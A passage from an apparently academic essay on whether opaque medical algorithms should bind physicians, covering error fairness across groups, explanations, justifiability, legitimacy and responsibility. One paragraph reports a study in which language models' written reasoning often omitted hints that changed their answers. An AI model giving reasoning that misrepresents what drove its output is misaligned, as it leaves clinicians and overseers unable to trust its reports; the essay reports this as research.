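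Monaghan adds that a procedure's general reliability does not justify trusting an output when its failure was predictable. His example is a world map in the Mercator projection, which correctly shows that Germany is larger than Belgium but makes Greenland look about as large as Africa. The map's accuracy about Germany does not justify trusting it about Greenland. Similarly, a physician should not rely on an algorithm's good overall record when her patient belongs to a group for which it is known to perform badly.

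### Who bears the errors

Monaghan argues that a highly reliable procedure can lack legitimacy if its failures fall mostly on one group. He imagines a criminal justice system that is right 90 per cent of the time, with nearly all its mistakes falling on a minority. Members of that minority can reject the verdicts on the ground that the procedure "clearly does not work for us". Citing the system's overall accuracy does not answer their objection, because other people get most of the benefit.

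Holm tests this idea on 100 patients, 80 from a majority group and 20 from a minority. In each of his three cases, the algorithm is right about 90 patients, and all 10 errors are missed cases of retinopathy.

| Case | Correct, majority | Correct, minority | Error rate, majority | Error rate, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 0% | 50% |
| B | 70 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 12.5% | 0% |
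| C | 75 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 6.25% | 25% |

Accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer any of these cases. On Monaghan's argument, as Holm applies it, the minority can reject the procedure in Case A and the majority can reject it in Case B. In Case C, each group suffers five errors, but a member of the minority is four times as likely to suffer one. (Holm's article says about three times, because it puts the majority's rate at "less than 8%".) If the burden should be proportional to group size, the majority should suffer eight of the errors and the minority two, which is 10 per cent of each group.

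These error rates are calculated over everyone screened, although an algorithm can miss retinopathy only in people who have it. Suppose that in Case C the disease affects 10 of the 80 majority patients and 10 of the 20 minority patients, so the algorithm misses half the cases in each group. Case C is then fair by the standard that Moritz Hardt and colleagues call equality of opportunity, which requires the same detection rate in each group among people who have the disease. The proportional distribution would be very unfair by that standard, since the algorithm would miss eight of the majority's ten cases and two of the minority's ten. Where the disease is more common in one group, a clinic generally cannot satisfy both standards unless it makes no errors.

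The detection rate seems the better measure of whether the algorithm "works" for a group. The other figure still matters, because a quarter of the minority patients in Case C go home with undiagnosed disease. But this is partly because more of them are ill. That gives the health service a reason to screen them more often, but it doesn't obviously give them a reason to reject the algorithm.

Monaghan's objection is also hard to assess without knowing what would replace the procedure. Suppose that before the practice in Case A bought its algorithm, the physicians were right about 60 of the 80 majority patients and 8 of the 20 minority patients. The algorithm is right about all 80 majority patients and 10 of the 20 minority patients. Minority patients may resent the developer for building an algorithm that works so much better for other people, and they can fairly demand a better one. Until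 they get it, a physician who ignored the algorithm's results for their sake would miss more of their disease.

Now suppose the physicians had been right about 14 of the 20 minority patients. The algorithm is still far more accurate overall, with 90 correct decisions to the physicians' 74, but it does worse for the minority. It is sensible to follow the algorithm for the majority and the physicians for the minority, which gives 94 correct decisions. This is both fairer and more accurate than following the algorithm for everyone, and a physician has no duty to comply with it when her patient belongs to the minority.

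Monaghan considers a similar way of dividing up a procedure and rejects it. If a court is reliable for white defendants and unreliable for Black ones, one might say that it runs two procedures, only one of which is legitimate. He finds this ad hoc and worries that it has no stopping point. Each new difference in reliability would create another procedure until every case had its own, and then only correct decisions would be legitimate. In medicine, the division has a natural stopping point, because a clinic can divide patients only into groups large enough for someone to have measured how well the algorithm performs in each. Regulators already do something like this. The FDA authorised IDx-DR for adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and only for photographs from one model of camera.

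Monaghan's conditions may not be enough for a hospital that wants physicians to comply. He uses "legitimacy" to mean a permission to exercise power and says in a footnote that it implies no duty to obey, though he also discusses whether people can reasonably be asked to obey. Holm asks when stakeholders should accept a decision, which is closer to asking when physicians should comply. If legitimacy is only a permission, a hospital is permitted to use an accurate and fair algorithm, but its physicians may have no duty to follow it.

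This gap is easy to overlook with IDx-DR because, as Holm describes its use, the practitioner has no expertise in reading retinal images and so has no opinion of her own to give up. A physician who has examined a mole through a magnifier does have one, so an argument for deferring to the algorithm must also show why she should give it up.

### Paul and Paula

Equalising errors between groups can require a clinic to treat two people with the same risk differently. In Holm's example, Paul and Paula belong to different groups and have the same risk score, but only Paula gets a referral.

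Error rates can differ between groups because risk is distributed differently within each group. Suppose a clinic has 200 specialist appointments for 200 men and 200 women, and its risk scores are accurate for everyone. Among the men, 100 have a 40 per cent risk of retinopathy and 100 have a 5 per cent risk. Among the women, 100 have a 20 per cent risk and 100 have a 5 per cent risk. If the clinic refers everybody whose risk is above 10 per cent, it fills its appointments exactly. It can expect to miss 5 of the 45 cases among the men (11 per cent) and 5 of the 25 among the women (20 per cent). The error rates differ even though the scores are accurate and the cut-off is the same for everyone, which Corbett-Davies and Goel call the problem of infra-marginality.

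To equalise the rates without adding appointments, the clinic would have to move about eight of them from men with a 40 per cent risk to women with a 5 per cent risk. It would then miss about 18 per cent of cases in each group, but the total number missed would rise from 10 to nearly 13. Paula and Paul both have a 5 per cent risk, but Paula gets one of the eight appointments and Paul stays at home. He can complain that the clinic treated him worse than someone like him in every respect that mattered. The eight men who lost their appointments have an even stronger complaint, since their risk was 40 per cent.

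Holm admits that this is a very difficult question for anyone who cares about the distribution of errors. His answer to Paul is that "the decision is not really about you", because referral is a decision about a population. A general practitioner who acts as a gatekeeper to specialists has to help a scarce resource reach the people who need it, with the right balance of accuracy and fairness across groups.

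Paul would have to accept that a clinic with too few appointments must turn people away, and that it can't justify each refusal by looking at that person alone. But the reply doesn't explain why his sex should count against him. The clinic could hold a lottery among all the men and women with a 5 per cent risk. That would also be a decision about the population, and it would give him the same chance as Paula.

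The reply could also be used against the objection that Holm takes from Monaghan. If the clinic can tell Paul that the decision is not about him, a defender of pure accuracy can say the same to the minority in Case A, since the decision is about how many of the 100 patients get the right result. Monaghan's argument depends on the idea that a procedure must be justifiable to the people it affects. Holm can answer that group fairness is a feature of the population, while Paul's complaint concerns one individual. This distinguishes the two complaints but doesn't explain why only one of them should count.

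Evidence that Paula's score understated her risk would be a much better answer. If developers had trained the model mostly on men, a woman with a score of 5 per cent might have a true risk of 12 per cent, and a lower cut-off for women would correct the error. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept such corrections. They warn that the recorded outcomes may be biased, that the same feature may predict different things in different groups, and that the training data may not represent the people on whom the system is used. In one of their examples, from criminal justice, women are typically less likely to commit another violent crime than men with similar records. A score that ignores sex therefore overstates women's risk, and Wisconsin uses separate tools for women and men. Accurate scores may thus require inputs such as sex, which is one reason Holm rejects a general ban on them.

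Holm insists that Corbett-Davies and Goel value the single cut-off only because it maximises accuracy, and that other writers have mistaken it for a principle of fairness. But Corbett-Davies and Goel can also be read as defending such a principle. They call treating similarly risky people alike an "alternative fairness concept" and say that it follows widely accepted legal standards, though they allow exceptions where a decision greatly affects other people. On either reading, Paul can appeal to the principle himself. When the scores are accurate, his complaint seems sound, and a clinic that wants to find more of the women's cases would do better to add appointments or improve the test than to refuse him a place because he is a man.

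### What "more accurate" leaves out

Both sides of this dispute assume that someone knows how accurate the algorithm is. Even for IDx-DR, one of the better-studied systems in medicine, accuracy depends on what the system is supposed to find. It looks only for retinopathy. In the pivotal trial, 11 participants had an enlarged cup in the optic disc, a possible sign of glaucoma, and six of them received a negative result. The system had not made an error by its own standard, but a specialist who examined the whole eye might well have noticed the enlarged cup. A comparison limited to retinopathy would therefore miss part of what the specialist does.

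An algorithm's measured accuracy also depends on how the disease is defined. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy* reviews a Dutch study that compared the algorithm IDx-DR with the judgement of three retinal specialists. IDx-DR's sensitivity to retinopathy that needed a referral was 91 per cent under one set of grading criteria and 68 per cent under another. A physician who disagreed with the algorithm could therefore be less accurate than it under one set and more accurate under the other. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* also notes that the evidence for AI screening comes mainly from studies of diagnostic accuracy, with few trials of what happens to patients.

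Results vary considerably with the patients and the setting. In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) tested the system on 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital. Staff there used no eye drops to widen the pupils and could not retake photographs the software had rejected, whereas the American trial allowed both drops and retakes. IDx-DR returned a diagnosis for only 63 per cent of the patients, compared with 96 per cent of the trial participants whom the expert readers could grade. Patients who received a diagnosis averaged 46 years old, and those whose photographs the software rejected averaged 61. The photographer's skill also mattered, as one nurse failed to get any image from 16 per cent of her patients and another from 3 per cent.

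When IDx-DR did return a diagnosis in the German study, it overstated the severity of the disease in 41 per cent of patients and understated it in 5 per cent. Hunfeld and colleagues regard overstatement as the safer error because it does not endanger the patient. They are right about that patient, but an unnecessary referral may take an appointment from someone who needs it more. Even with a good test, many referrals are unnecessary when few of the people tested have the disease. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes a trial of a newer system with a sensitivity of 93 per cent and a specificity of 91 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the participants had more than mild retinopathy, and about two in five of those the system flagged did not have it.

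Small trials provide little evidence about whether error rates differ between groups. Abràmoff and colleagues found that race had no significant effect on IDx-DR's sensitivity, but if retinopathy was equally common in all groups, only about 56 of the 198 participants who had it were Black, too few to rule out a difference of ten percentage points. Their accuracy figures also include only people with usable results from both the algorithm and the expert readers. This excluded 34 of the 265 Black participants (13 per cent) and 34 of the 557 white participants (6 per cent). According to the trial report, people with and without usable results did not differ significantly in race, but a gap this large between two groups would be unlikely to arise by chance.

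*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025) reports that eight commercial systems, tested on 1.2 million images in an English screening programme, performed equitably across subgroups. According to the AOP's *UK researchers test performance of AI algorithms* (2025), the researchers had invited 25 companies to take part, so the result does not cover the products of the 17 that did not.

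The pivotal trial also did not compare IDx-DR with the general practitioners it would serve, or with any other practising physicians. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly detected 33, 34 and 73 per cent of cases, but those studies involved other patients. *Clinical setting-dependent diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence and store-and-forward diabetic retinopathy screening* pools studies of AI and studies in which staff sent photographs to a distant specialist. Its estimates imply a sensitivity of about 87 per cent for AI and 81 per cent for the specialists, but this is also a comparison between different studies, and it concerns retinopathy of any severity. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes checked as often as they should, so for many patients the realistic alternative to the system is no examination.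 That is an excellent reason to use it in general practice, but it gives an ophthalmologist no reason to defer to it.

Accuracy can change after validation. According to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, the FDA cleared version 2.3 of the software in 2022 using data from the original trial. Its sensitivity was 87.7 per cent, against 87.4 for the old version, and its specificity was slightly higher. This shows that the update had not made the software worse at reading photographs from 2017, but not whether patients, or the staff who photographed them, had changed in the meantime.

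A clinic that treats the algorithm's results as binding will have trouble finding out when they are wrong. In the pivotal trial, 25 of the 581 people whom IDx-DR cleared had more than mild retinopathy, and the researchers knew this only because expert readers had graded everyone. In ordinary practice, a patient with a negative result isn't screened again for a year, and nobody learns of an error unless the next screening catches the disease or the patient's sight gets worse. To keep checking that the algorithm is accurate enough to follow, the clinic would have to send a random sample of cleared patients to a specialist, using some of the appointments that the algorithm was meant to save.

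## Must a binding decision come with reasons?

Suppose a hospital keeps checking an opaque algorithm that ranks treatments, and the results stay accurate and fair between groups of patients. The algorithm then recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed (an example from Bjerring and Busch), and she asks her surgeon why.

A patient who asks for reasons could want three things. She may want to know how the system computed its output, for instance that it relied mainly on her age and a code in her records from the genetics clinic. She may want to know why the recommendation is correct, for instance because she carries a gene variant that makes a second cancer likely. Or she may want to know why the hospital lets this system decide, which depends on who approved it and on what evidence. The answer to one question may not help with the others. The clinic's code may have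 affected the output only because women who attend that clinic often carry such variants, so a surgeon who learns about the code still doesn't know whether the patient carries one.

### The comparison with lithium

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, contrasts two views of when a clinician is justified in using an opaque output. On the validation view, it is enough that the system has passed the tests of safety and reliability that medicine applies to drugs and devices. On the explanation view, the clinician also needs a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the output to help her understand why the system gave it.

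Alex London's comparison of algorithms with drugs supports the validation view. Psychiatrists prescribe lithium though nobody can explain why it works, and physicians prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism. London argues that medicine knows too little about causes for physicians to insist on an explanation before they use something that works. If a well-tested drug is acceptable without an explanation, a well-tested algorithm should be too.

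The comparison is fair about mechanisms, but a psychiatrist who prescribes lithium knows why she chose it for this patient. He has bipolar disorder and resembles the people in the trials. If she prescribes whatever an opaque system recommends, she may not know which facts about him led to the recommendation.

A randomised trial of the policy of following the system would not remove this difference, because it would average the effects of many treatments, whereas a trial of lithium measures the effect of one. Suppose the breast cancer system recommends a smaller operation for 950 women and the removal of both breasts for 50, and all 1,000 receive what it recommends. The trial could count as a success even if, compared with ordinary care, the system spared 30 of the 950 a recurrence but gave 20 of the 50 an operation they did not need. The surgeon needs the results for women like the 50, and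 there may be too few of them to give a clear answer.

Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that aspirin works the same way from year to year, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. An algorithm that never changes can also go out of date. In their example, a system correctly treats cancers from one postcode as more likely to be severe because of a toxic factory there. The factory closes, but the system still rates cancers from that postcode as more likely to be severe. Surgeons then remove tumours that would never have harmed anyone, and since the patients do well, the mistake is hard to spot. Véliz and colleagues believe only randomised trials would reveal it. This is mainly an argument for better and more frequent testing, although a surgeon who knew that the postcode affected the output might have suspected a problem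 sooner.

### Reliable belief and justified action

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend reliance on opaque systems with a theory of justified belief called computational reliabilism. Under this theory, a physician is justified in believing an output if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if nobody can follow the process. For example, if a system that calculates chemotherapy doses is reliable, an oncologist is justified in believing that the dose it gives is right.

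The theory defines a reliable system as one whose next results are more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable system that has so far been lucky. The definition does not specify how much more likely, so the theory depends heavily on four indicators of reliability taken from earlier work on computer simulations. Developers compare the system's results with known solutions and experimental data. They check whether a result reflects something real or is an artefact of the model. They also consider how well similar design and programming methods have worked before, and they rely on expert judgement.

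Durán and Jongsma focus mainly on the experts, partly because a system may be more reliable in one hospital than in another. This is awkward for anyone who wants the algorithm's output to bind those experts. If their judgement is part of the evidence that the system is reliable, their disagreement has to count as evidence that it isn't. One physician's doubt about one mole would be very weak evidence, but similar doubts from many physicians could be much stronger.

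Durán and Jongsma also argue that using a second model to explain an opaque one doesn't solve the problem, because somebody still has to show that the second model describes the first correctly. A convincing picture doesn't show that. But their own theory suggests that if a good record can justify belief in an opaque model's diagnosis, a good record of predicting that model's behavior could justify belief in the second model's explanation of it. Véliz and colleagues note that Durán and Jongsma are not entirely consistent about transparency, since they deny that trust requires it but later call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability.

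Durán and Jongsma do not think a justified belief is enough to justify acting on it. They imagine an algorithm that correctly detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Some physicians would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups could believe the output and say they were putting safety first.

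In their reply, Véliz and colleagues agree that a justified belief that a patient has cancer does not by itself justify giving him chemotherapy. They add that an opaque system can make it harder to decide what to do, because its output may already include part of that decision. A recommendation of chemotherapy might depend on how the developers weighed a longer life against pain, and neither the patient nor his oncologist could find out how they did so.

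Durán and Jongsma attribute such problems to a lack of choice, not to opacity, and propose that systems offer a ranked list of treatments with their risks. However, a ranking still contains a judgement about what matters. The patient could rank the treatments herself from their predicted results, but then the system would no longer be making the decision.

### Explaining a treatment to the patient

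Holm bases his case for explanations on shared decision-making, in which clinician and patient discuss the evidence and the patient's values together. If the surgeon can say only that the system is very accurate, she cannot tell the woman why removing both breasts is more likely to go well than the alternatives. Holm accepts that validation alone can sometimes justify a clinician in deferring to an opaque system, and he asks for more only where the principles of shared decision-making apply. This fits his view that referrals need no explanation, though the boundary is not sharp, since a man with a mole may also want to discuss whether to see a dermatologist.

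Holm's definition requires an explanation of why the system produced its output. The example of the two breasts supports a slightly different demand, that the patient get a justification of the treatment. If the surgeon learns that the code from the genetics clinic had a large effect on the result, she still can't tell her patient why the operation would be good for her. She can explain this if she finds the gene variant in the test results, even if the model never used those results. An account of the computation helps the patient only if it leads to a justification of the treatment.

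### Heat maps and the gas law

Post hoc explanations may also fail to describe the computation. A common kind is a heat map, which colours parts of an image red if they had a large effect on the output and blue if they had little. If the map of a mole is red along the border, the physician knows that something there affected the output, but not what. Holm discusses this as the "interpretability gap". Because people tend to find confirmation of what they already think, the physician will probably assume that the model responded to the irregular edge that worries her, when it may have responded to a hair.

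The lack of reasons matters when the output is binding, because a physician who doesn't know whether the model used the border's shape can't tell if she would be counting it twice by weighing it herself. Holm suggests adding a written statement of which features mattered, with as much detail as its readers need. This would partly solve the problem if the statement were accurate.

Critics object that the rationale given in a post hoc explanation may not be what caused the algorithm's output. Holm quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's claim that such explanations "must be wrong" because they misrepresent how the opaque model reaches its output. Rudin would instead use models that people can follow from the start, such as a short points score, and she disputes the common assumption that these are less accurate.

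Holm answers with an analogy to the ideal gas law. The law falsely assumes that molecules take up no space and do not attract one another, but it still explains why heating a sealed container raises the pressure inside. Holm argues that if an idealised model can give a genuine explanation of a gas, a simplified model could give one of an opaque algorithm. He grants that developers have yet to produce explanations that meet the standards of well-tested scientific models, but thinks it is too early to assume that they can't.

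The analogy answers the objection that an explanation must be exactly right. But physicists know roughly when the gas law fails, at high pressures and low temperatures, and a physician would similarly need to know when an explanation is likely to be wrong. Suppose a simplified model matches the opaque one on 950 of 1,000 moles, and the physician disagrees with the algorithm about 100. If all 50 mismatches are among those 100, the explanation is wrong in half the cases where she has most reason to read it. Developers could measure this easily enough, and a hospital ought to ask for the figure before it relies on the explanations to settle disagreements.

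### Justifying the decision instead of the computation

Justifiability is the capacity to show why a decision is correct, rather than how the system computed it. Some philosophers now argue that a justifiable algorithm doesn't need to be transparent. They imagine one model that produces the decision and a second that constructs an argument for it from medical evidence, the patient's circumstances and relevant moral considerations. The argument doesn't have to reflect how the first model reached the decision.

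Suppose a physician orders the usual dose of a drug for an 80-year-old woman, and the algorithm halves it. A true account of the computation might be that the output depended on her age and her ward. The physician knew both facts and sees no reason in them to change the dose. But a justification might be that last week's blood test shows failing kidneys, which would clear the drug slowly. Her age and ward were only proxies for this fact, which makes the lower dose right. The physician had overlooked the test and can now look it up.

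Defenders of justifiability make a similar argument about fairness. People check whether an official has acted fairly by asking whether the stated reasons were good and consistently applied, not by trying to read the official's mind. They could check an algorithm's justifications in the same way. A list of the variables the model used would be less informative, since accurate scores may require an input such as sex.

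Contesting a decision is supposed to work the same way. A patient has to show that the decision was wrong by the appropriate standards, and how the model reached it is irrelevant. Justifications should also make it easier to decide when to trust an algorithm, because an argument for a wrong decision has to contain a false statement or a mistake in reasoning, which a physician reading it may catch.

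The argument about fairness seems too strong. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in 2019 that an American algorithm for allocating extra care underestimated the needs of Black patients because it predicted medical costs, which were lower for Black patients than for equally ill white patients. Defenders of justifiability point out that these facts do not settle who should get the care. If it should go to those who need it most, the algorithm was wrong, but if it should go to those who would benefit most, costs might conceivably be a good guide. Still, people could not have understood the bias without knowing that the algorithm predicted costs, and a separate justification for each patient might have sounded reasonable every time.

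A set of justifications can also be unfair even if each is reasonable. Suppose a man and a woman both have a 12 per cent risk of retinopathy. He gets an appointment because his risk is above 10 per cent, and she is turned away because hers is below 15 per cent. Either cut-off might be defensible, so only someone who compares the two cases will notice the problem. Defenders of justifiability recommend regular audits, which would probably work if the hospital kept all the justifications and paid someone to compare them.

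Justifications will not necessarily make decisions more accurate either, because physicians can find fault with good arguments as well as bad ones. Suppose a physician reads the justifications of the algorithm that is right about 940 of 1,000 moles, and objects to 40 of the 60 that support a wrong answer and 47 of the 940 that support a right one. She does well, catching two thirds of the errors and raising a false alarm in only 5 per cent of the other cases. But if she reverses the decision whenever she objects, she corrects 40 mistakes and makes 47 new ones. To improve accuracy, she would have to raise fewer than 40 false alarms, which becomes harder as the algorithm becomes more accurate.

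### What people subject to power may demand

The arguments so far treat reasons as a means to better decisions, but people may have a claim to reasons even when the decisions are good. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher makes an argument of this kind about public bodies whose decisions are coercive, such as courts and regulators. He defines an algocracy as a system of governance in which algorithms structure and limit how people can take part. He distinguishes the privacy worry that such systems collect data secretly from the legitimacy worry that people cannot understand how they work.

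Danaher models his argument on David Estlund's worry about rule by experts. If good outcomes make a procedure legitimate, and some people are better at identifying those outcomes, it seems to follow that those people should have most of the authority. The same reasoning would favour algorithms that outperform people. Danaher sees this as a threat because citizens would lose the ability to take part in, or even understand, the decisions that govern them. A human supervisor may not help much, since she will struggle to second-guess an output she can't interpret.

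He thinks both results and procedure matter. Caring only about results, he argues, could justify cruelty to witnesses if it made verdicts more accurate, and caring only about procedure could justify a respectful process that clearly led to bad decisions. He is pessimistic about keeping the advantages of algorithms without losing human control and comprehension.

In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) replies that opacity makes a decision illegitimate only when it leads to further wrongs, such as a violation of the public's rights. Volkov adds that algorithms do not seem to be subject to the relevant obligations in the way that human decision-makers are. That makes little difference in a hospital, where the people who adopted the algorithm have obligations even if the algorithm has none. But Volkov's account of opacity is helpful because it gives critics a reason to specify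 the harm. An opaque recommendation to remove both breasts may prevent the woman from giving informed consent, whereas one to repeat an eye test in 12 months deprives the patient of much less.

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. In his view, even well-used power is in tension with those people's freedom and equality, so the powerful must use it for good ends, in the right way and with the right to do so. Lazar argues that power used to govern must also meet a **publicity requirement**, meaning that any reasonably competent person in the community must be able to check that those who govern have the right to do so and use their power legitimately.

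Lazar illustrates this with a town that appoints 100 litter constables by a secret random draw and keeps no record of the result. One of them orders a passer-by to pick up some litter. The constable's appointment was real, but nobody can verify it. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables authority. Raz's remark that authorities must be knowable supports a similar conclusion.

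Under the publicity requirement, Lazar wants people to be able to find out what rules a system applied, what data it used, whether it treated like cases alike, whether a tiny change in the input would have reversed the result, and which people were responsible. The requirement does not oblige anyone to explain the inner workings of a neural network. The powerful owe this duty mainly to the political community, and they can often satisfy it by explaining the system as a whole rather than each decision. A health service could meet much of the requirement by publishing the mole algorithm's cut-off, the reasons for choosing it, and the error rates for each group of patients.

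Lazar argues that justifications alone are not enough. They can show that a decision was good, but not how those in power reached it or whether they had the right to make it. He also observes that people may need an explanation most when a decision was unjustified. This is a serious objection to replacing transparency with justifiability, but it leaves open whether a patient needs to know how the model computed her result. She might need to know only how the hospital chose, tested and used the model.

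Lazar treats medicine as a partial exception. He agrees with critics that a patient would choose a mysterious treatment over an explicable one that works less well, but he attributes this to special features of medicine. Researchers can test the treatment in randomised trials, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors' interests coincide with those of their patients. These conditions don't always hold when an algorithm makes a binding decision. If a health service raises the cut-off for referral to shorten its queue, its interests conflict with the patient's, and its physicians can no longer refer a patient when they disagree with the algorithm. In that case the exception does not apply, and the health service owes a full public account of the cut-off.

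### Can physicians explain themselves?

John Zerilli and colleagues ask whether critics of opaque algorithms apply a double standard. A dermatologist may recognise a melanoma at a glance and only afterwards mention its irregular border. Nobody can inspect her brain to check whether the border convinced her. Durán and Jongsma draw on this argument, and add that physicians take responsibility for scans from machines they do not fully understand. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, suggest that people worry less about opaque human decisions partly because they have an illusion of understanding them better than algorithmic ones.

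Lazar thinks this takes too bleak a view of human reasoning. He also argues that institutions do not need access to an official's private thoughts, because she can say what procedure she followed, what evidence she used and who authorised her to decide. Algorithmic systems could in principle provide the same information.

The double-standard objection therefore works against anyone who insists on knowing exactly how an algorithm computed its output, since no physician could explain her own judgment that precisely. But it doesn't excuse an algorithm from giving any reasons. A colleague can ask the dermatologist whether she would worry as much about the same border on a child, then check her answer and hold her to it next week. An algorithm that returns only "benign" gives him nothing to check or hold it to. It is also reasonable to demand more information about an algorithm than about one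 physician, because a dermatologist's bad habit affects her own patients, while an error in widely used software, or a single choice by the company that sells it, can affect patients in hundreds of practices.

### Fluent rationales from language models

A large language model can answer the colleague's question about the child and as many follow-up questions as he likes. It can also generate a page of reasons for almost any output. If the hospital uses one to explain the mole classifier, the explanation is post hoc and has the weaknesses already described. A language model that makes the decision itself might seem better able to report how it did so.

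Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested such reports in 2025 by slipping hints about the answer into questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1's about 39 per cent. Newer models have replaced both, and the questions did not come from clinics, so the percentages may not apply to a current medical system. But a hospital cannot assume that a written rationale faithfully records the computation, and would have to test this for the system it uses.

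A rationale can justify a decision even if it doesn't describe how the model reached it. If the model writes that the 80-year-old woman has failing kidneys, the physician can check the blood test, and it doesn't matter whether the model used the result. A rationale is much less useful when the physician can't check it. A statement that the mole's pigment network is regular only repeats the disputed judgement in more technical language, and a fluent paragraph may persuade her more than it should.

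A language model also can't establish the hospital's right to let it decide. It might write that the medical board approved it after a trial, but the physician would need to see the board's decision and the trial results, with the names of the people who signed them.

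## Who must answer for a decision an algorithm made?

Suppose the man with the mole goes home because his practice treats the algorithm's output as binding, and 14 months later a surgeon removes a melanoma that has already spread. He may want the discharge explained and anyone who was careless disciplined, and he will need money while he can't work. Mishra, in *Black-box AI in Medicine*, finds that writers on AI use "accountability" for all of these, although he can get one without the others. For example, an insurer can pay him without explaining the discharge.

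Answerability might be a condition of authority because people who expect to explain their mistakes take more care. If that were the only reason, a hospital could replace answerability with thorough audits. But the practice also exercised power over the man when it sent him home, and even if the audits were excellent, he can reasonably demand that someone justify how it used that power.

A person or institution can answer for a decision that someone else made. Jurors usually give no reasons for a verdict and can't be punished for an honest mistake, but an appeal court can review the trial and the state can compensate a person it wrongly imprisoned. An algorithm's inability to answer for its outputs therefore doesn't prevent them from binding a physician, provided that someone else answers for them.

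### The responsibility gap

It may be hard to find someone who must answer for the decision. In *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026) describe a "responsibility gap", an idea they trace to Andreas Matthias's 2004 work. A gap exists when an AI system's decision wrongs someone and no human meets the central conditions for being responsible. In the case of the mole, the physician wanted to refer the man but had no control over the outcome. The developer knew that the model misses some melanomas but knew nothing about him. Blaming the model would be pointless, since it can't lose a licence or compensate him.

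This argument leaves out the practice's managers, who knew the algorithm's error rate, or should have, and chose to stop the physician from referring patients it had cleared. They didn't know about the man's mole either, but someone who makes a rule for a thousand patients can answer for it without knowing each of them. If the rule was sensible, perhaps because the physicians would have missed more melanomas, the man may have suffered a misfortune for which nobody deserves blame, as can happen with a careful physician too. There is a gap in responsibility only if nobody can show that the rule was sensible, or if it was not and nobody can be held to account.

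Pozzi and Santoni de Sio point out that the responsibility gap involves more than blame. A physician who loses control may also be unable to justify a decision to her patient or meet her own professional standards. Finding a responsible manager helps less with these problems than with blame, because the physician still has to answer the man when he asks why he can't see a dermatologist.

### Keeping the physician responsible

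The usual solution is to keep the physician responsible for whatever she does with the algorithm's output. In an interview for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a psychiatrist said that if a colleague trusted the machine and the patient killed himself, the colleague would still be at fault. This rule has advantages when the algorithm is an adviser, because the patient knows whom to ask and the physician has a reason to check the output. But it is indefensible when the algorithm's decision overrides hers, because it would punish her for a decision she tried to prevent.

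The difficult cases are those in which a physician is formally allowed to override the output but has little practical ability to do so. *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) describes a hypothetical clinic that buys a fast, accurate system, asks its physicians only to review the outputs, and gives them more patients because reviewing is quick. A physician with 20 minutes for 40 outputs has 30 seconds for each and will probably approve nearly all of them. Holding her responsible for all 40 gives the patients someone to sue but doesn't give her more control. Giorgetti and colleagues borrow the term "liability sponge" for someone who takes blame that belongs partly to the manufacturer or to the hospital that set the schedule.

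Funer and Wiesing (2024), in *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support*, propose a way to tell when a physician really has the power to decide. They think a physician deserves discretion only because it helps her serve her patients. If an algorithm serves them better, she has no right to ignore it, though she may depart from its recommendation if she has arguments that it is not best for a particular patient.

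To use her discretion, a physician needs enough information to judge whether the algorithm's output suits the patient, including how good the training data were and what evidence there is of benefit. She doesn't need to understand the origin of every recommendation. She also needs the competence to use this information, which includes knowing the system's error rates and the limits of its task, and being able to explain them to the patient. Finally, she must be free to deviate from the recommendation. A hospital can remove that freedom by ordering her to comply for non-medical reasons, leaving her too little time for review, or paying her in a way that discourages it. Funer and Wiesing warn that without solid legal safeguards, recommendations may become "quasi-commands" that physicians follow for fear of legal consequences.

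These conditions of autonomy also work well as conditions of fair blame. If a hospital never told the physician that the mole algorithm performs poorly on dark skin, the hospital should answer for her failure to doubt it. Their argument also allows a hospital to limit physicians' discretion where patients would benefit. But if the hospital makes the algorithm's output binding, the physician is no longer free to deviate from it, which removes the basis for holding her responsible.

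### Answering for an output she cannot assess

A physician who is free to reject an opaque model's output may still be unable to tell whether it is right. Mishra considers a model that reads brain scans for signs of stroke. When expert witnesses judge a physician's diagnosis, they examine how she reasoned from the dark areas on the scan to a blocked artery. They can't do this if she relied on a model whose reasoning nobody can follow, so the ordinary standard of care seems not to apply. Mishra replies that the profession can adopt a different standard, one that would require physicians to consider the model's stated confidence and its past performance on similar tasks.

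Under such a standard, the physician answers for relying on the output, not for the output itself. She could be asked whether the photograph of the mole was sharp, whether developers had tested the model on patients like this one, and whether she had noticed any good reason to doubt the output. Physicians already answer for laboratory results in much the same way.

This works less well when she disagrees. She can honestly tell the man that she thought he should see a dermatologist but followed the practice's rule because the algorithm is right more often than she is, and he may accept that as a justification for complying. But she can't sincerely argue that his mole was harmless, and if he asks why the practice adopted the rule, she will have to send him to someone else.

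### Meaningful human control

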